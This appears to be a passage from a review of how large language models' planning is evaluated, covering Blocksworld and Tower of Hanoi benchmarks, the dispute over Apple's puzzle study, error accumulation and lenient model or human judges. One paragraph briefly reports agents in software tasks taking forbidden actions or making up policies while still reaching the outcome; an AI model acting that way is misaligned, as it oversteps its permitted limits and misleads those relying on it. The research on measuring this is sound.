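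The study has four sets of tasks, each growing in a different way. The mean gaps in the table follow from the plan lengths the researchers list.

| What grows | Tasks | Valid plans | Shortest plans | Mean gap of valid plans | Solved by LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the towers | 48 | 13 | 13 | 0% | 2 |
| Height, number of towers and number of targets | 33 | 16 | 16 | 0% | 7 |
| Number of towers, one target in each | 43 | 14 | 9 | 10% | 5 |
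| Number of towers, two targets in each | 50 | 18 | 5 | 22% | 10 |

Gemini 3 Pro solved 61 of the 174 tasks, and most of its solutions (43) were as short as possible. The longest of these 43 had 788 steps. The study's main text gives a success rate of about 58% for both sets of tasks in which only the number of towers grows, but the detailed results show 33% and 36%.

However, the shortest plans are less impressive than they sound. When each tower holds at most one target, the towers don't affect one another, and the obvious method of clearing each target and then stacking the targets in order gives a shortest plan. When two targets are in the same tower, a solver has to decide what to do with the upper one while digging out the lower one. In those cases, the share of valid plans that were also shortest fell to 5 in 18, and the other 13 were 20% to 46% too long. Bohnet and colleagues take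 this to mean that the model has learned the best strategy for independent towers and falls back on a cruder one when it has to interleave them. That seems right, and it suggests that the model is skillfully applying a strategy more than searching for the best plan.

The comparison with LAMA also favors the model, because the classical planners had only 60 seconds per task. LAMA's longest plan in this study had 614 steps, but given 30 minutes in the competition domains, it found a Blocksworld plan of 1,194 steps. Even with 60 seconds, LAMA found the shortest plans on two of the tasks with two targets per tower. Its plans had 84 and 106 steps, while Gemini 3 Pro's had 110 and 132.

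The study's evidence on attribution comes from the model's intermediate text. On solved tasks, Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 tokens of this text per step of the shortest plan, across all the sets. The researchers take this as a sign that the model simulates the task one step at a time. Looking up a stored answer would not take more work for a deeper tower, so the pattern is evidence against the simplest form of retrieval. But a model that drafted its plan a few times before submitting it would also use a fixed number of tokens per step. The researchers quote passages in which the model lists the blocks above a target, but these are summaries written for users, and Kambhampati's warning about reading such text literally applies to them too.

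They also turned the tasks into abstract graphs, with nodes and links in place of blocks and towers. Gemini 3 Pro solved 41 of these in the three sets where they tried it, compared with 43 in Blocksworld, though it failed on some easy ones.

### No guarantee, and a larger bill

A classical planner builds its plan from legal actions and checks that it reaches the goal, so any plan it returns is valid unless the program has a bug. If it runs out of time, it returns nothing, whereas a language model that fails usually returns an invalid plan. In the study by Bohnet and colleagues, at least 15 of Gemini 3 Pro's invalid plans were exactly as long as a shortest valid plan, including one of 1,284 steps, in which nobody would find the mistake by reading.

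*Planning in the LLM Era*, a 2026 position paper, makes this objection in general terms. It calls direct planning with language models unsound, because a plan may be invalid, and incomplete, because the model may miss a plan that exists. It adds that these methods often use substantial resources without giving better solutions on unseen problems. The last point doesn't fit the benchmark of Corrêa and colleagues, where the tasks were new and the best model came out slightly ahead. The first two points are correct, but they concern whether to rely on a model rather than whether it can plan.

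The more serious objection in practice is how much computing power the models use. Goebel and Zips measured an average of 141 seconds per task for o1 and 113 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. These times are well under a planner's limit of 10 or 30 minutes, but the models run on far more powerful hardware. The benchmark compares the solvers' results without adjusting for this difference.

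Jendrik Seipp, one of the researchers behind the benchmark, accepts much of this. In the abstract of his talk for the *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026) at ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning, he repeats that the latest models beat the strongest classical planners in several domains. But he adds that using a language model as the planner is "rarely the best choice". He would rather have the model write components for a classical planner, which is faster and cheaper, uses far less energy, and can keep guarantees such as a shortest plan. His two claims are compatible, since a model may be able to plan even when another method is the better choice.

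*Planning in the LLM Era* recommends a similar division of labour, in which the model writes a solver for a whole family of tasks and people verify the solver before using it. *Language Model Planners do not Scale, but do Formalizers?* (2026) reports that some models do this without error in Blocksworld, even with up to 10^165 possible states, which is roughly the number a hundred blocks allow. The same paper cites "overwhelming evidence" that models, including reasoning models, do poorly when they have to solve sufficiently complex tasks themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro did fail on 115 of 360 tasks, but the best classical planner failed on 126, so a limit on the size of the tasks a solver can handle doesn't show whether it plans. The number of states is also a poor measure of difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro solved a task with 12 towers of more than 300 blocks each because it had to dig through only one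 of them.

### Whether the models just know these domains

New tasks rule out memorised plans, but models may still have learned from their training data how to solve problems in the same domain. Blocksworld is decades old, and the web has many explanations of how to solve it. Goebel and Zips raised this concern after even models without extended reasoning did well in a lift domain from the 2000 competition, which suggested to them that the training data had covered it. Their tasks, unlike the new ones, had been public for years.

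Corrêa and colleagues tested this worry by removing all meaningful names from the tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro then solved fewer of them but remained competitive with the best planners, so familiar words account for only part of its success. A solver can also be given a method in advance and still count as planning, as LAMA does with the search method its programmers supplied. But LAMA's method works from any PDDL file, while a method specific to Blocksworld is useless in Sokoban. The results on the ordinary descriptions seem to support the conclusion that current models can plan in domains like these, though their ability varies by domain.

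### Models newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of this benchmark with newer models. The closest validated test uses a sliding puzzle, in which the solver slides numbered tiles around a 4 × 4 board with one empty cell. Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, gave seven models 320 boards, three times each, and asked for a shortest solution in one response, without tools or feedback. Some boards had one to three blocked cells. A program replayed the moves in order and stopped at the first illegal one.

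| Model | Valid plans | Shortest plans | Mean extra moves in valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100% | 26.7% | 8.3 |
| Fable 5 | 100% | 24.0% | 9.7 |
| Opus 5.5 | 100% | 10.1% | 13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2% | 0% | 30.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5% | 0% | 28.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 0% | 19.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 0.8% | 19.8 |

The shortest solutions ranged from 10 to 40 moves. The researchers knew these lengths because they chose boards that can be solved with every move bringing a tile one cell closer to its place. No move can reduce the tiles' total distance from their places by more than one cell, so that total is the length of a shortest solution.

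In 960 plans each, the top three models made no illegal moves and always reached the goal. They also solved every board in a second set, where the shortest solutions take 50 or 60 moves, but used on average 71 to 99 more moves than necessary. A solver that fills in the board piece by piece, as people do, would produce much the same pattern of reliable but increasingly roundabout solutions. The puzzle is only one domain, and a well-known one, and the boards exclude those where a tile has to move away from its place first. Within these limits, the results suggest that the best models of late 2026 are much more reliable than Gemini 3.1 Pro was on the competition tasks, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

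Newer models also do better when they have to plan from pictures. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on five kinds of visual puzzle, including connecting pipes and untangling ropes. The models took one action at a time and received a new image after each, and a simulator checked whether they reached the goal. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 49.8% of 1,500 episodes and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4.2%, while people scored at least 83% on every type of task in an earlier version of the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro also answered only 19% of separate questions about such scenes correctly, so much of its difficulty was probably in understanding the images.

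## The case that many recorded errors come from the test

Even a test with a sound validator can be unfair to the model. The task may have no solution, or the required answer may be longer than the model can write. Some researchers think such faults explain many of the recorded failures. Their main example is a 2025 dispute over a paper from Apple.

### Apple's puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, on four puzzles that they could make larger one piece at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks has to move from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and no disk may lie on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a row have to swap sides. They can slide into the single gap or jump over one checker of the other colour, but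 they can't move backwards. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Blocks World is a version of Blocksworld with three stacks.

A simulator for each puzzle checked the plans and recorded the first illegal move. It accepted any valid plan, not only the shortest. The researchers analysed 25 answers per model at each size and let the models write up to 64,000 tokens. As the puzzles grew, accuracy declined and then dropped almost to zero:

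| Puzzle | Length of the shortest plan | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2^n − 1 moves for n disks | 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | (n + 1)² − 1 moves for n checkers of each colour | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | 11 crossings for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | roughly proportional to the number of blocks | about 30 blocks |

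Near the collapse, the models began to write less intermediate text, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Putting a solution algorithm in the prompt barely changed where they failed. The researchers concluded that these models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks".

### Lawsen's reply

Alex Lawsen replied the same month with a comment, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which argues that the collapse mainly reflects how Apple's team designed the experiment. Lawsen credited the model Claude Opus with most of the writing.

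One objection is that some plans are too long for a model to write out. To move the largest disk in the Tower of Hanoi, a solver first has to move all the others out of the way and then move them back on top afterwards. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so 10 disks need 1,023 moves and 15 need 32,767. Lawsen estimates that a model uses 10 tokens per move, so listing the moves would take about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13. By that estimate, a model limited to 64,000 tokens could not write out a plan for 13 disks, however well it understood the puzzle.

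River Crossing had a worse fault. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Apple's team tested such cases and counted every answer as a failure, so a model that correctly called the puzzle impossible would have scored zero.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen concedes there were too few trials for firm statistics.

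### Which objections held

The objection about unsolvable puzzles is right, and Apple's team dropped those cases from the revised paper. But the models had already failed on the puzzle with three pairs, which is solvable.

The team also dropped Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The length limit still can't explain the collapse, because a plan for 8 disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the limit. Lawsen's first version put the largest puzzle that would fit at 6 or 7 disks, which would have matched the results, but commenters pointed out that it wrongly assumed models write out the whole list of moves again at every step.

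The corrected version argues instead that models choose to stop early. It quotes one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Some answers in Apple's tests may well have ended this way. But a plan that only stops early can still be executed and just doesn't reach the goal, whereas Apple's simulator found wrong moves, typically around move 40 with 8 disks and within the first 100 or so with 10.

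The programs are weaker evidence than they seem. The same few lines solve the puzzle for any number of disks and are a standard textbook exercise, so a model could reproduce them from memory. Apple's team compares the request for a program to a student's request to use software in an exam on integration. That reply is fair if the question is whether a model can carry out the steps, but it doesn't support the broader claim that the models lack a general method for the puzzle, since a correct program contains one.

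Apple's experiment with supplied algorithms has a weakness too. The prompt for the Tower of Hanoi contained the usual recursive method, but the prompt for Checker Jumping contained a procedure that tries every legal move and backtracks from dead ends, so the model still had to search. Only the Hanoi result shows that models had trouble carrying out a method that leads straight to the solution.

### Replications with Gemini 2.5 Pro

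Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the two most disputed tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and began each new prompt from the position the model had reached. Although this kept every answer short, the model still failed at around 8 disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without making progress.

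In River Crossing, the team used only puzzles that have a solution, and the model solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That puzzle is easier than it sounds, because two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and so on until everyone is over. Actors always stay with their own agents, and 100 pairs need 197 crossings. This supports the Apple team's point that a bigger boat makes the puzzle less suitable for testing planning. Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few solutions exist. But it had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, the size at which the models Apple tested collapsed, so not all reasoning models fail there.

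The limits have risen since then. GPT-5's valid plan of 1,729 steps, described in the previous section, is longer than a solution for 10 disks. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles, still reports a sharp collapse in performance once a plan becomes longer than the model can keep track of.

### How small slips add up

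Apple's scoring was all or nothing, so a plan with one illegal move counted the same as a blank page. That is the right rule for anyone who wants to use the plan, but it says little about how well the model handles each step. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes T steps with probability p^T. At 99% accuracy per step, a 16-step plan succeeds about 85% of the time and a 100-step plan about 37%. For the Tower of Hanoi, the formula gives these success rates:

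| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 1.7% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 3.8% |

A model that is always 99% accurate on each move would thus solve most 5-disk puzzles but almost no 10-disk ones. Its first errors would also come early, with half of its attempts going wrong by move 69 in any longer plan. The early errors that Apple's team found rule out the token limit as the cause, but they are what accumulating slips would produce. The same goes for the test with short answers, because one bad move still made the whole attempt fail.

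*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) separates planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). Its test requires only execution. The prompt assigns numbers to common words, and in each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. When Qwen3-32B answered without writing intermediate text, it almost always got the first turn right, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake.

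Reasoning models lasted much longer. When they received all the words at once, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. Keeping track of a puzzle is probably harder than addition, since a model can add numbers in any order.

### Where errors are not independent

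The formula p^T assumes that every step is equally risky and that errors don't influence one another. Sinha and colleagues tested the second assumption by writing wrong answers into the earlier turns. Models that wrote no intermediate text, even very large ones, then made more mistakes at turn 100, but the reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not. This effect matters little on an all-or-nothing test, because the first error already makes the plan fail. It matters more on such a test that the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, even when all the earlier answers were correct.

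Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that assuming independent errors fit their data badly. They asked three models for the first c moves of a 10-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle with shuffled disk labels. Accuracy collapsed as c grew, even though the prompt contained a rule that determines which disk to move at each step. The collapse can't come from failing to find a plan, because the prompt supplied the method.

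One proposed explanation is that small inaccuracies in how a model attends to earlier text build up over a task, and the model produces a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold. If the total can drift in two independent directions, accuracy is 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)), where c is the number of moves and r is a noise rate. A model that completes 100 moves half of the time would then complete 50 moves 94% of the time and 200 moves 16% of the time. With independent errors, the figures would be 71% and 25%. When inaccuracies build up, accuracy therefore stays high for longer and then falls more steeply, which looks even more like a sudden loss of ability.

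Errors can also cluster at particular steps. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the best strategy and asked for one move at a time, each in a fresh prompt that showed only the current position. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini got no step wrong more than 8% of the time. In Checker Jumping, it made almost no errors at most steps, but in the larger puzzles it got a few steps wrong more than half the time.

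Sampling a model's answer several times and taking a vote can correct scattered errors, but not a step where the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) solves a 20-disk Hanoi puzzle by splitting it into 1,048,575 single moves and sampling answers for each move until one leads by a set margin. This shows that a model's single steps can be reliable enough for a very long plan, although the researchers divided up the task for the model.

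A plan with a slip at move 40 is still invalid, and the validated success rate should count it as a failure. But the slip is weak evidence that the model had no method, especially if it had followed one correctly for 39 moves.

### Valid plans that score as failures

Some scoring programs reject plans that would work. *NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind benchmark of trips, meetings and appointments, extracts the dates, places and times from an answer and requires all of them to match a single reference plan. The researchers say they added constraints to leave only one solution to each trip and appointment task, but an example in their paper has several. The task is to find half an hour between 9:00 and 17:00 on Monday when Harold and Patrick are both free. Harold is free all day, and Patrick is busy at 9:00–9:30, 10:30–12:00, 12:30–13:30, 14:00–14:30 and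 15:00–16:30. The reference answer is 9:30, but 10:00, 12:00, 13:30, 14:30 and 16:30 would also work. However, the prompt includes five solved examples, which may teach a model to pick the earliest time.

The trip-planning tasks depend on an unstated convention that a flight day counts as a day in both cities. One task asks for 5 days in Helsinki, 5 in Barcelona and 6 in Florence within a 14-day trip. Those stays add up to 16 days, so they fit only if each of the two flight days counts twice. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini count a flight day only for the city of departure, which leaves the task with no solution. In the paper's tests, GPT-5.4 scored 5.3% on trips and Gemini 3 Flash scored 98.4%, although GPT-5.4 scored over 80% on both meetings and appointments. The gap on trips seems more likely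 to come from how the models count days than from how well they plan, but only a rescoring under the other convention could confirm this.

Strict matching doesn't explain every low score. Zheng and colleagues examined ten trips that GPT-4o got wrong. Seven used a flight that doesn't exist, which is an error under any convention, and three broke a date constraint. One of the date errors looks like the counting problem again, because GPT-4o gave each city its full number of days, which turned an 8-day trip into a 10-day one.

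Parsers can also miss valid plans. The benchmark's search pattern for flights requires the word "Day", a number, and the cities in the form "from A to B", so it would miss "Day 5: fly Helsinki–Barcelona". PlanBench counts unreadable answers as failures, while Apple's team analysed only answers in the requested format, which can raise the score. If 60 answers in 100 are valid, 20 are invalid and 20 are unreadable, the success rate is 60% under PlanBench's rule and 75% under Apple's. A language model can judge answers in any format, but it may accept invalid plans.

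### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists use two terms from the linguist Noam Chomsky to distinguish an underlying ability (*competence*) from what someone does with it on a particular occasion (*performance*). In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf illustrate the difference with a student who does well by cheating, without knowing the material, and another who knows it but fails out of anxiety. They observe that researchers often use the distinction to discount a model's successes but hardly ever to excuse its failures, although psychologists apply it to people in both directions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists prompt format, context length and output limits among the factors that can affect a model's performance.

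*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises a related worry about grammar tests, where critics may expect near-perfect scores from a model but overlook people's mistakes. Critics could apply the same double standard to puzzles. Few people could write out 1,023 Tower of Hanoi moves without a mistake, but nobody would conclude from a mistake that they hadn't understood the puzzle.

Sceptics can reply that this excuses any failure. If we always assume that something interfered with the model, no result could show that it lacks the ability, just as no success rate could count against Kambhampati's idea of retrieval. Apple's team also regards the reliable execution of steps as part of reasoning, so they would count a slip as a failure of reasoning.

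The claim that an obstacle in the test caused a model's errors can be tested if its supporters name the obstacle in advance, remove it without making the planning easier, and drop the claim if the model does no better. The output-limit explanation failed this test when Gemini 2.5 Pro still made errors at 8 disks while writing short answers. Lawsen's request for a program was not a proper test, because it removed both the long answer and the need to work through the puzzle. Asking for a program that solves an unfamiliar puzzle would be fairer.

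If models merely slip, their errors should also be scattered across the steps. They are in the Tower of Hanoi, but not in Checker Jumping, where o4-mini repeatedly got the same steps wrong despite being given the strategy. Even there, the form of the request mattered. When Pushkin and Abbé asked for the next eight moves instead of one, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got the hardest steps right more often. Combining these longer answers with voting let o4-mini solve puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour, whereas asking for single moves had failed beyond 11.

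## How far the success rate moves when the evaluator changes

Although a flawed test can hide a model's ability, a lenient evaluator inflates the success rate by counting plans that would fail. The most direct way to measure this inflation is to score the same plans with different evaluators, human or automated.

### A judge that accepted 92 plans out of 100

Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, made this comparison for GPT-4, using it as both planner and judge on 100 Blocksworld tasks they generated. The planner received the rules in English, one solved example and the task. The judge received the rules, the task and the planner's answer, and had to decide whether the plan was valid and, if not, explain why. The planner received the judge's comments and tried again until the judge approved a plan or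 15 rounds had passed. They then checked the last plan for each task with VAL.

| | Valid according to VAL | Invalid according to VAL | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 54 | 38 | 92 |
| Judge rejected | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The apparent success rate was 92%, but the validated rate was 55%. The judge accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected only one valid plan. It classified 61 plans correctly, six more than if it had accepted every plan.

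GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 tasks with a single attempt and 55 when it judged its own plans and could try again, though the researchers note that the extra attempts alone could explain the gain. With VAL as the judge, it solved 88. On 50 tasks, the researchers also varied how much feedback VAL gave the planner. The planner solved 37 when VAL returned only "valid" or "invalid", and 43 whether VAL reported the first error or all errors. The researchers conclude that the level of detail hardly matters, but 50 tasks are too few for a difference of 12 percentage points to settle the question.

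### From the apparent rate to the validated rate

A short formula links the two rates. Let s be the validated success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) the share of valid plans that the evaluator accepts, and FPR its false positive rate. The accepted plans consist of valid plans, which make up s × TPR of the total, and invalid plans that slipped through, which make up (1 − s) × FPR. Therefore

apparent rate = s × TPR + (1 − s) × FPR.

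For the GPT-4 judge, TPR is 54/55, or 98.2%, and FPR is 38/45, or 84.4%. The formula gives 0.55 × 0.982 + 0.45 × 0.844 = 0.54 + 0.38 = 0.92. Solving it for s recovers the validated rate from the apparent one:

s = (apparent rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR) = (0.92 − 0.844) / (0.982 − 0.844) ≈ 0.55.

This is bound to work here, because both error rates come from the same 100 plans. If the error rates stayed the same for other models, a model would score about 84% with no valid plans and 98% with only valid ones. The whole range of planning ability would fit into 14 points, so one point of apparent success would correspond to about seven points of validated success. With 100 tasks, chance alone shifts an apparent rate of 92% by almost 3 points, which makes s uncertain by about 20 points. A correction is therefore possible in principle but nearly useless for a judge this lenient.

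The 84% also doesn't measure how often this judge passes a wrong plan, because the planner tried again after each rejection. Most of the wrong plans that the judge caught therefore never entered the final count, while every wrong plan it passed did. The planner averaged 3.48 attempts per task. If that average covers all 100 tasks, the judge checked about 348 plans and rejected about 256. If all the rejected plans were invalid, it passed 38 of about 294 invalid plans, or 13%. If some of them were valid, the true rate is higher.

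Even a 13% chance of accepting a wrong plan, however, would inflate scores if the planner can retry. If each of 15 wrong plans has an independent 13% chance of passing, at least one passes 88% of the time. A score of around 84% is therefore realistic for a planner that produces only wrong plans, if it can keep trying until the judge accepts one. The same judge might give a much lower score to a planner that submits one plan per task.

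### Scoring with some of the rules removed

An automatic check can also be lenient if its rules are incomplete, and looser rules can only raise the success rate. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) deliberately loosened the rules to find out what was wrong with GPT-4's failed Blocksworld plans. In one version, actions had no preconditions, so every action was possible at any time. In another, actions had no delete effects, so any fact that became true stayed true. For example, a block remained clear even with another block on top of it. A third version dropped both preconditions and delete effects.

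The flawed plan for the three-block task, which puts A on B and then tries to pick up B from underneath, passes under either relaxation. Without preconditions, the arm can pick up a covered block, and without delete effects, B still counts as clear. In both cases, "A is on B" remains true while B moves onto C, so both goals hold at the end. However, a plan that stacks A on B without ever picking A up passes without preconditions but fails without delete effects, because the arm never holds A.

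GPT-4's success rate was 34% under the full rules and rose as the rules became looser. With both relaxations, about 39% of the plans still missed the goal, so the most lenient success rate was around 61%. *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024), the slides for a talk, gives about 25% instead of 39%, which would make the most lenient rate about 75%. If 34% of plans are valid and all of them pass, the most lenient check's false positive rate (the share of invalid plans that pass) is 41% by the paper's figure and 62% by the slides'.

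A plan fails the most lenient check only if it omits a stacking step that the goal requires. Stacking x on y is the only action that makes "x is on y" true, and with both relaxations nothing can prevent or undo that action. Between a quarter and two fifths of GPT-4's plans therefore lacked a necessary step. Another 27% to 41% had all the necessary stacking steps but broke a rule or undid a goal already reached. Only this second group fits the diagnosis that models can produce the right steps but can't keep them from interfering with each other.

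Agents that act in software can get similar credit when a test checks only the outcome. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) scores the same runs by outcome and then again with a check of the procedure, which disqualifies a run if, for example, the agent took a forbidden action or made up a policy.

| Model | Retail tasks, outcome only | Retail tasks, with procedure | Airline tasks, outcome only | Airline tasks, with procedure |
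|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2 | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

On the retail tasks, the stricter scoring also moves Mistral from ahead of Kimi-K2 to behind it, because it counts procedure as well as outcome. A language model made many of the procedural judgments. The researchers agreed with 89.3% of a sample of 150, so the lower figures are good estimates but not validated rates.

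### What human raters accept

Everyday tasks often have no formal model, so researchers ask people to rate the plans. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) used 88 household tasks, such as "make breakfast". Ten raters answered yes or no to whether the listed steps would complete each task. A household simulator called VirtualHome tested whether the plans were executable. A plan passed only if the simulator recognised every action and object and every precondition held, so a plan that took milk from a closed fridge failed.

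| Source of the plans | Raters accepted | Executable in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 78% | 8% |
| Codex, 12 billion parameters | 65% | 18% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 29% | 39% |
| GPT-3, with each step translated into an allowed action | 66% | 73% |
| People | 70% | 100% |

Raters thought GPT-3's plans were at least as good as those written by people, but the VirtualHome simulator could run only about one in 13 of them. A plan that the simulator can't run may still be sensible, because VirtualHome supports just 42 kinds of action and can't interpret a step like "microwave the chocolate milk", which any person would understand. When a second language model replaced each step with the closest allowed one, the simulator could run far more of the plans but the raters liked them less, so which version of GPT-3 plans better depends on the evaluator.

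However, some ratings were too generous. For "Go to sleep", one small model offered the single step "Go to bed". The researchers found that raters sometimes accepted plans like this because they, too, overlooked the common-sense steps in between. Executability scores can also mislead. GPT-2 scored higher than the much larger GPT-3 mainly because it often copied the example from the prompt, which was an executable plan for a different task.

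People seem to judge plans better when they have exact rules and a small task. In a second experiment in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, 48 people worked on a Blocksworld task with a plan suggested by GPT-4. Three accepted a wrong suggestion, and two of those submitted it as their own answer. If the suggestions were wrong as often as GPT-4's plans in general, about 32 people saw a wrong one, so the false positive rate was around one in ten. But when 50 people worked on such a task without help, 11 wrote a plan with an illegal action. Kambhampati warns in his slides that users who don't know how a domain works may be happy with plans that nobody could execute.

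The layout of an answer can also make errors harder to find. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic questions in six formats, some with a planted error. The most popular format, preferred by 26%, gave a plan and then carried it out, while 22% preferred plain step-by-step reasoning. But participants located the planted error in 57% of the flawed plan-first solutions, compared with 96% of the flawed plain ones. They also saw errors in 19% of the correct plan-first solutions and 8% of the correct plain ones. Each percentage is based on only a few dozen answers, and the questions were not planning tasks, but the results suggest that readers can prefer an answer with a tidy plan even when it is no easier to check.

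### How much a plan resembles a correct one

Comparing a plan with a reference plan avoids the need for human raters, but it measures similarity rather than whether the plan would work. Huang and colleagues counted the steps a plan shares, in the same order, with a human-written plan, and divided by the length of the longer plan. Two people's plans for the same household task never scored above 0.489 against each other, so a low score is weak evidence that a plan would fail.

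*How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) combines text comparison with VAL. An action earns one point if the reference plan has it in the same position, half a point if it is in a different position, and less if only part of it matches. One Blocksworld plan from Gemma 4 26B earned 1.87 points against a four-step reference, although its first action was illegal because the block wasn't on the table. Partial credit is reasonable for describing failed plans, which is how the researchers use it, but a success rate based on it would reward plans whose first action can't be executed.

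In their VAL results, 58.3% of the invalid plans broke a rule at the first action. Excluding empty answers, plans averaged 3.55 executable actions, while the shortest valid plans averaged 9.47 actions. The researchers take this as a sign that the models don't keep track of the state, but the first action requires no tracking, because the prompt describes the initial state in full. A model that fails there has misread or ignored the task or the rules. Small errors that add up over a long plan can't explain a failure at the first action either, so that defence, which works well for the Tower of Hanoi, doesn't cover most of these invalid plans.

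### Whether newer judges have closed the gap

On short plans with explicit rules, GPT-5 has very nearly closed it. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 to sort plans from PlanBench into valid and invalid. About 57.6% of the plans were valid. GPT-4o accepted 40.4% and GPT-5 accepted 57.6%, with almost no errors on individual plans. The false positive rates of these two judges follow from the precision and recall in the paper, and the formula then shows what each judge would report for other planners:

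| Judge | Valid plans accepted | Invalid plans accepted | Apparent rate if no plans are valid | If 25% are valid | If 75% are valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, at the end of the 2023 loop | 98% | 84% | 84% | 88% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 3% | 3% | 19% | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 99.7% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 25% | 75% |

GPT-4o was too strict. It rejected about a third of the valid plans and put the success rate 17 points too low. So not all language models that judge plans approve nearly everything. A judge's effect on the measured success rate depends on both of its error rates and on how good the planner is. Strict judges lower the rate most for strong planners, while lenient judges raise it most for weak ones.

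Ramani and colleagues also had the models translate each plan and its goal into a formal description for a program to check. Even a reliable program checks the wrong problem if the translation is faulty. GPT-5 did worse this way than when it judged the plans directly. Its translations were unusable for 6.9% of the plans, and its accuracy on the rest was 95.9%, compared with 99.6% for direct judging.

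GPT-5 had everything it needed in this test, because the prompt contained the rules, the initial state, the goal and the plan. The plans also came from a benchmark, and a model may be less alert to the mistakes that it makes itself. Most plans outside such benchmarks have no complete list of rules, and then researchers can usually compare a judge only with people:

- In *Plan-Bench* (2026), which tests planning from images, the judge agreed with human evaluators on all 200 cases in a sample.
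- In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), the best of five judges, Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with human annotations on 92.2% of 720 samples if it had a reference answer and on 80.8% if it didn't.
- For *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), the researchers agreed with the judge's final evaluation in 43 of 50 cases, or 86%.

If a judge and a human disagree on 8% of the plans, their success rates can differ by at most 8 points, and by less if some of the disagreements cancel out. With Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, the limit is 8 points when it has a reference answer and 19 when it doesn't. The 19-point limit is the relevant one for new tasks, which don't have reference answers yet. But both limits are relative to human ratings, which can also be wrong. A judge that overlooked the same missing steps as Huang's raters would agree with them perfectly.

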